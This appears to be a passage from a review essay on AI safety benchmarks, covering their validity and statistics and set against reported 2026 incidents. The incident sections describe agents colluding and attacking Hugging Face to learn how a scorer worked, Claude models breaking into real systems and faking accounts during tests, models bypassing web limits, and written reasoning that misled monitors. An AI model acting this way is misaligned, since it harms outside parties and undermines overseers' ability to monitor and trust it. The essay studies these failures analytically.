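The models in that study are now old, and later work suggests that such correlations can depend heavily on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records labeled correctly correlated at 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

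They also saw an apparent tradeoff between this measure and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A tradeoff reported from a handful of models may therefore be due to chance.

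The scoring formula mattered again. R-Judge's main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU on the same 20 models. F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

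AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, but the second-lowest score on a set of hard science questions. It may have refused more often than the others, but it may also have been too weak to finish the harmful tasks.

AgentHarm seems to measure compliance with harmful requests. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, though the range of uncertainty was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, the result doesn't show that AgentHarm measures an agent's safety in general.

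Studies also differ in what they count as capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of risky behaviour by agents, found a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety scores and general capability. It measured capability with ratings from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had treated as an alignment benchmark.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how averages can create a correlation. It tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). Removing each model's average and each language's average left a correlation of −0.03, so a model that was unusually good at a language was no harder to attack in that language. The original correlation came from overall differences between models and between languages, which could have many causes besides capability.

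### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Correlations between total scores can't show whether the items within a benchmark measure the same thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines this for HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the four, the average pass rate is already between 92% and 94%. These datasets are saturated, meaning they can still catch a new model that does much worse but are of little use for ranking good ones. On HarmBench, the fourth, the average was 67%.

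Saturation is common in AI benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks of all kinds that found high or very high saturation in 29.

To see whether HarmBench measures one thing, the audit uses item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. It describes each item by two numbers. The difficulty b is the level of ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. A model with ability θ passes with probability

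P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (θ − b)))

Here "ability" means the tendency to refuse. For an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of passing, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If a is 0.5 instead, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability.

If one tendency explains all the answers, a single number θ for each model should predict them well. To test this, the researchers took the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items, held out a fifth of the results, and fitted several versions of the theory to the rest. One version gives each model three separate abilities for refusing direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted works.

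The predictions were compared by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the prediction gave to what happened. A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.322), or 72%.

| Version | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, standard form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, same discrimination for every item | 0.330 | 72% |
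| One ability, allowing for lucky passes | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The figure of 0.470 makes the case against a single ability look stronger than it is. The standard form includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so it should fit the visible answers at least as well. The reported fit statistics imply that it fits them much worse, which suggests the fitting procedure didn't find a good solution. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The model with three abilities still did better in all five random splits of the data.

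Much of that advantage seems to come from the 100 copyright items. Whether a model can reproduce a song or a book depends largely on what it memorized in training, so a model may pass because it doesn't know the text. Without these items, predictions based on two abilities had a log-loss of 0.278 and those based on one ability had 0.293, which means they typically gave the actual result a probability of 76% and 75%, respectively.

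The full HarmBench score doesn't measure a single tendency, as the audit concludes. But a reader who drops the copyright items can probably treat the rest as measuring roughly one tendency, since refusals of direct requests and refusals of requests inside longer texts correlate at 0.785.

A mixed score can also create misleading differences between companies. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models on each of the three abilities separately, only one remained. They warn that this second step could hide real differences, because it estimates each ability from the same items it then tests. The results also depend on two AI judges, since an answer passed only if both gave it full marks.

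### Three abilities across eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for underlying factors shared across benchmarks. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on every benchmark. A single factor explained 47% of the differences among models, and three factors together explained 77%.

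The clearest factor is called refusal strictness. Ability on HarmBench had a correlation of 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. Both had negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests. An average of HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard could therefore stay the same while a model went from refusing very little to refusing almost everything.

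A second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, labeled contextual harm, is harder to interpret. It consists mainly of AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that grade answers by searching for fixed phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead assumes that each benchmark it studies measures a single "safety ability". This assumption simplifies the mathematics and makes shorter tests possible, but the HarmBench results show that researchers need to check it.

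The savings can be large. An item gives the most information about a model when the outcome is uncertain. In item response theory, the information is

a² · P · (1 − P)

An item that a model has a 50% chance of passing is about 25 times as informative as an equally discriminating item that it has a 99% chance of passing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked each new item according to the model's earlier answers and recovered the scores on several benchmarks from about ten items, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. This suggests that most items on those benchmarks add little when comparing models. A short test can't replace a search for rare failures, though, because it relies on a new model resembling the models used to choose the items.

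The same method can help detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. To test this, the researchers told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, but only for one type of harm or after a trigger phrase. Their statistic flagged at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models.

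If a model was extra cautious on every item, the pattern looked normal, so an auditor would need older results from the same model for comparison. The models were also following an explicit instruction, and a model that hid its behaviour for its own reasons might do it more skilfully.

### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Analysing a benchmark's scores cannot reveal a danger that none of its items test for. Yu and colleagues therefore read the papers behind 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test for known dangers with items chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of a known danger, five cover problems already known in other areas of machine learning, and only two are designed to find entirely unforeseen behaviour.

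It isn't surprising that the last number is so low, because a researcher who can write a test for a danger has usually foreseen it. Tests for known dangers are also necessary, just as car makers need crash tests for ordinary collisions. The imbalance becomes a problem when a company treats a good result on known dangers as evidence about unknown ones.

Most benchmarks in the sample also do not measure how severe a failure is. Of these benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures, which gives an insult the same weight as a working recipe for nerve gas. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the levels on earlier research, industry standards or similar grounds. The sample also includes 143 benchmarks (68%) that test isolated messages rather than conversations.

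These percentages are better as a guide to common weaknesses than as precise estimates. The team read papers in batches until they found no new patterns, which happened after about 160, and then continued to 210 as a check. This is a good way to find types of problem, but it doesn't produce a random sample. Yu and colleagues say readers should treat their counts as indicating trends.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews language-model benchmarks in general, using a more systematic procedure. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 2,189. A language model then reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment, so the results describe general benchmarking practice more than safety testing.

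Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a test with 200 items, the difference between pass rates of 93% and 90% could easily be due to chance if the two models' errors are unrelated, but a leaderboard without error bars still ranks one model above the other. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety papers in their sample acknowledged uncertainty in some way, though typically as a disclaimer.

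About 78% of the papers in the larger review defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness", which many alignment benchmarks try to measure. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept. The reviewers' standard for evidence was low, since an argument that the test reflected what users want could count.

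The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a paper. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but a figure as low as 16% probably reflects a real gap. The review also covers only what papers report, so it can't show that any particular benchmark is invalid, since a team may have run checks that it left out of its paper.

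### From refusal rates to exposure

To estimate exposure, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, two categories with similar refusal rates turn out very differently:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
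| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15% |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.12% |

For sexual content, the calculation is 0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115, or about one request in 87. For violence, it is 0.152 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012, or about one in 830.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A summary table in the paper has the refusal rates and results of the two categories swapped, but not the frequencies. Applying the paper's formula to the table's inputs gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence, not the printed 1.15 × 10⁻², and about 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, not 1.2 × 10⁻³. The table therefore makes exposure to violent content look ten times as common as exposure to sexual content, when the estimate is roughly the reverse.

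Even the correct figures leave out severity, and people who talk to a free research chatbot may ask for different things than other users do.

The refusal rates above come from AIR-Bench 2024. On an updated version, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, entirely because their companies' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. *RefusalBench* suggested that refusals of biologists' requests might also come from a company's interface.

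Yu and colleagues also try to turn a benchmark score into money, using requests for copyrighted text as an example. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of such requests when testers used jailbreaks. About 1% of real requests look like jailbreaks, and roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit. A platform with 3.65 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591 could then expect to lose

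0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

The paper gives the result as "on the order of" $10,000 and describes the calculation as an illustration. Most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, so the assumed 1% is probably too high. But the expected loss depends on the average award, which a few enormous awards pull far above the typical one. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the paper's cutoffs suggest, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected loss rises to nearly $180,000. The calculation is useful mainly because it exposes these assumptions, which a failure rate of 0.6% alone leaves out.

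A newer example in the same paper covers US teenagers who talk to chatbots about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT (59%, compared with 3% for Claude). The burden estimate would help a health official decide which product to look at first, but a company could lower its burden just by losing customers. A parent choosing between the two products should care more about the failure rates, which are equal.

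### Developers who don't use published benchmarks

Papers rarely report what happens to a benchmark after publication. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The interviewees thought benchmarks should be used to measure progress, compare models and hold companies accountable. But those in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their own products. They relied on internal evaluations based on attempts to break the system, records of real use and user feedback.

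Several benchmark developers didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it, and so had little reason to maintain it. Another thought that companies often publish safety benchmarks for public relations.

The interviewees knew that benchmarks go out of date. Training data may come to include the test items, models may all reach the top of the scale, and the dangers may change, as with the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs. Yet only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and that person estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The others had not updated theirs since publication and didn't plan to, because updating takes time and new data and brings little reward.

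The interviewees also disagreed about what to do when human labellers disagree. One organized repeated training sessions and discussions because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses about mental health were harmful. Another considered disagreement informative, since people in different parts of the world find different stereotypes offensive, and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views. The first approach gives a model one score according to an agreed standard, while under the second the same answers could be safe by one group's standard and harmful by another's.

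Five interviews can uncover reasons that a count of papers would miss, but they can't show how common those reasons are. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints. They also overstate one result by writing in their discussion that the participants don't maintain their benchmarks, when one participant does.

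If large companies generally rely on internal evaluations, the public benchmarks that researchers have audited may have little influence on product decisions. Internal evaluations may be better, because companies can adapt them to what users do. But companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't check whether the scores rise with capability, or whether the tests mix different abilities or miss the most serious failures.

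## Incidents that the scores did not cover

Companies rarely share their internal evaluations, but they sometimes have to explain them after something goes wrong. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had interfered with real computer systems during tests. Some of the reports also describe what earlier tests had found, so readers can check whether any safety score had indicated the risk.

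### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

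The investigators, from the evaluation organization METR and the safety group Redwood Research, trace the attack to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with such targets looked for other ways to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In an extreme case of Goodhart's law, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they realized that this was unethical and outside their task.

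A refusal rate couldn't have predicted the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a test program and had turned off the filters that normally block such work. A measure of cheating would have been more useful. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR report, states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. That figure pointed to the right tendency, but it covers only successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents cheat on impossible tasks. It also doesn't indicate that hundreds of agents might cooperate. Even one of the investigators was surprised, and wrote about it in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

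System cards, the reports that companies publish when they release a model, were unlikely to help, because about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Anthropic later tested its own models on a simplified version of the attack. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Researchers had also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, or earn high scores in unintended ways, and it attacked in 38% of runs. Reward hacking may therefore be a useful warning sign, though this evidence comes from a single altered model, and from a different company's systems than those in the original attack.

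### Four break-ins during supposed simulations

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

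- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut down automatically. It decided that the internet was a replica, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped after recognizing a real company.
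- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into a stranger's machine.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly written that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that they were real changed what it wrote without changing its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

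### What the system cards had reported

Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a simulated business, justifying the practice after first calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. These examples showed that the models sometimes explained away rules. But Anthropic considers the incidents more severe than anything in the cards, and admits that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

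In one case, a score did fall when it should have. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and its scores were still comparable to Mythos Preview's. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

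After the incidents, Anthropic built new tests to imitate them. One is a capture-the-flag exercise that a model can't solve without going beyond the permitted targets. Another gives the model ordinary technical work that it can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
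|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The two tests also gave different results for Mythos 5.1, which never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the exercises. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, yet it took harmful actions in the exercise less often than Mythos 5.1.

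A further test scores biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Nobody could have told from this score alone that Mythos 5 was the model whose biased reasoning worried Anthropic most. Even tests designed with the incidents in mind measure different things, and a developer who had chosen only one beforehand could easily have chosen the wrong one.

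The percentages are also hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because the scenarios were simulated, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests.

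Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, argue against dismissing harmful behaviour in simulations. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. If a model's claim to be in a simulation poorly predicts what it will do, evaluators shouldn't accept that claim as an excuse.

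### Sensitive forms and blocked websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases from October. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

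Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model covers topics including its safeguards, its behaviour as an autonomous agent and its tendency to reward hack. It omits the full results of one set of tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail somebody, attempt murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Anthropic didn't trust these results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations, because its output often included remarks that the scenarios were tests.

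This was an honest way to handle a measure that had stopped working, but a good result wouldn't have ruled out the false tip either, because a model can refuse to blackmail anyone and still fill in a form it should leave alone. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, and its newer case studies cover less dramatic failures, such as altering records or hiding a change to a program.

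One published measure came close to predicting the October cases. According to the Mythos Preview system card, as summarized in hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a million responses would include 100 such cases. But the figure covers only one model and doesn't distinguish a shortened link from a false police report.

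### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

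A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine of them before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. The monitor's count would still have shown a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor without such a penalty. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as true.

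Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input wouldn't work in every case. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor probably raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but this would take more computation and probably produce more false alarms.

### Agents in teams

Safety scores usually describe one agent at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams could act less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not.

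A calculation shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose a lone agent checks for a certain problem 80% of the time, so it misses the problem 20% of the time. Three agents checking independently at the same rate would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if each agent relies on the others and checks only 30% of the time, the team misses it 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time, more often than the lone agent.

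Agents can also draw each other into harmful projects. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A test of one agent with one task would not show this behavior.

### Nine runs out of 43

An incident proves that a failure is possible, but it is much harder to establish how often the failure happens. AISI's tests of hacking ability come closest to giving a frequency. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and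 AISI found no real-world harm.

With only 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 11% to 35%. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI counted such actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. If those 122 runs include the same 43, the other models took such actions in only one of 79 runs.

The rates are very different when other sets of runs are counted. In Anthropic's imitation exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time. When Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, it found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

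None of these results measures the rate of harm in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, the imitation exercise was designed to provoke failures, and the 141,006 runs mix several models and many tasks.

A single good outcome is as hard to interpret as a single bad one. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July statement that the behaviour the company most wanted to see was a model recognizing a real target and stopping unprompted. The internal research model had done this, but when researchers replayed the moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the chances aren't independent, the model might carry on indefinitely, and Anthropic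 doesn't know which is the case.

Which incidents become public also depends on who looks for them and who discloses them. AISI began its review after noticing data leaving a test system. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained its fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. That is some reassurance, although Claude did the second stage of the review. A company that searches this thoroughly may report more incidents than a careless competitor with worse models.

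Outside investigators face limits too. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on a scope for the Hugging Face investigation that excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They saw no sign that the model was lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour back to training and check whether the planned fixes would work.

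Incident reports also leave out the harms that safeguards prevent. Anthropic ran the filters that protect its public models on three of its four incidents and found they would have blocked all three. If the same filters stop an attack in ordinary use, there is no break-in to investigate. A filter's high test score may therefore reflect real protection, even though the public hears only about cases where the filter was off or failed.

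## Company safety claims and the argument that safety belongs to whole systems

Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models after the incidents of 2026. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July, it still rated the risk "very low". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, it rated the risk "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as adding that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

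AI companies publish safety ratings in several kinds of document. A safety framework describes which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A system card accompanies a model's release, and a risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date. In these documents, companies try to argue all the way from test scores to a conclusion about catastrophe, which most technical papers do not attempt.

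### Can Mythos 5.1 replace a world-leading weapons expert?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, after tests that included these:

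| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Design and prediction of RNA sequences, compared with 57 skilled people | Designs above the 75th percentile, predictions above the 90th |
| Prediction of which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialized protein model |
| Usefulness for weapons work, rated 0 to 4 by biology experts | Median of 2 |
| The same rating by three chemistry experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one gave it 0 |
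| Planning a defence against an engineered crop disease | Graders couldn't reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |

On both automated tests, the model passed levels that Anthropic had defined as notable. Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, and its conclusion depends mainly on weaknesses that it describes in words. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted whatever framing the user supplied, sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers, and made laboratory plans that ignored practical limits. No expert gave the model a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert.

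The crop exercise is the hardest result to fit with this conclusion. Five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence. The best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and Anthropic agrees with the organizers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The specialists weren't world leaders and there were only five teams, so the result doesn't show that the model reaches CB-2. But CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, and the model came close to doing that on this test.

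The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model without safety training, which may have had worse judgement than the released one. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz made a related objection to a similar assessment of another model, arguing that a weakness seen in a test offers little protection if a skilled user can work around it. Anthropic reports that better prompting partly fixes the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remain even with persistent effort.

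In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card for the next model and calls such judgements "ultimately a function of vibes". Graders estimated that reproducing its users' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this model doesn't reach CB-2 either, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. The complaint is also fair for Mythos 5.1, whose card doesn't name an expert rating or a combination of results that would count as CB-2.

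### Where the refusal scores go

A model that refuses to discuss a virus scores low on these capability tests however much it knows, so Anthropic took several of the scores from the version without safety training. It reports refusal scores in a separate part of the card. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but Anthropic doesn't cite this result as a reason for either weapons judgement.

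The model's own refusals aren't on Anthropic's list of protections for CB-1 either. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly because it scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. The company considers the remaining risk low, though not negligible, because of measures outside the model: programs that screen conversations in real time, limits on who can bypass them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, quick responses to new ones, and security against model theft. A technical paper that infers catastrophic risk directly from a refusal rate therefore does something that Anthropic avoids in its own card.

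Anthropic also sets some scores aside. In one test, the model had to design DNA fragments that could get past DNA manufacturers' screening and assemble into dangerous viruses. It met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the fragments would work, and plans to drop it. In a test of influence campaigns, the version without safety training scored in a range associated with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the test is saturated and the people being influenced were simulated.

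Both decisions rest on reasonable doubts about construct validity. The second also let the company discount a worrying result, but the company published the score and its reasons, so outsiders can disagree.

### An estimated speed-up of 1.9

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic assesses the second condition by looking for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI. It did not find that Mythos 5.1 met either condition. It no longer runs its automated tests of research skill, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It now relies mainly on staff experience and on internal measures, many of which it removed from the public version of its August risk report.

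Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach the threshold, and here Mowshowitz disagrees. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too low if a company must act only once a doubling is established, but clearly high enough if it must act unless it can rule a doubling out. The measurement can't settle which rule to use, and with so many internal measures withheld, outsiders can't do much to narrow the range.

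### Eight claims about misalignment

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) broke its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models having stronger covert abilities or recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

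Readers can dispute one claim at a time, which they can't do with a single rating. But the verbal probabilities are imprecise. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance of uncontained misalignment is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. If the same words mean 1% and 80%, which is also a natural reading, the chance is 0.2%, or one-tenth as much.

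### OpenAI's Critical model and DeepMind's harm estimates

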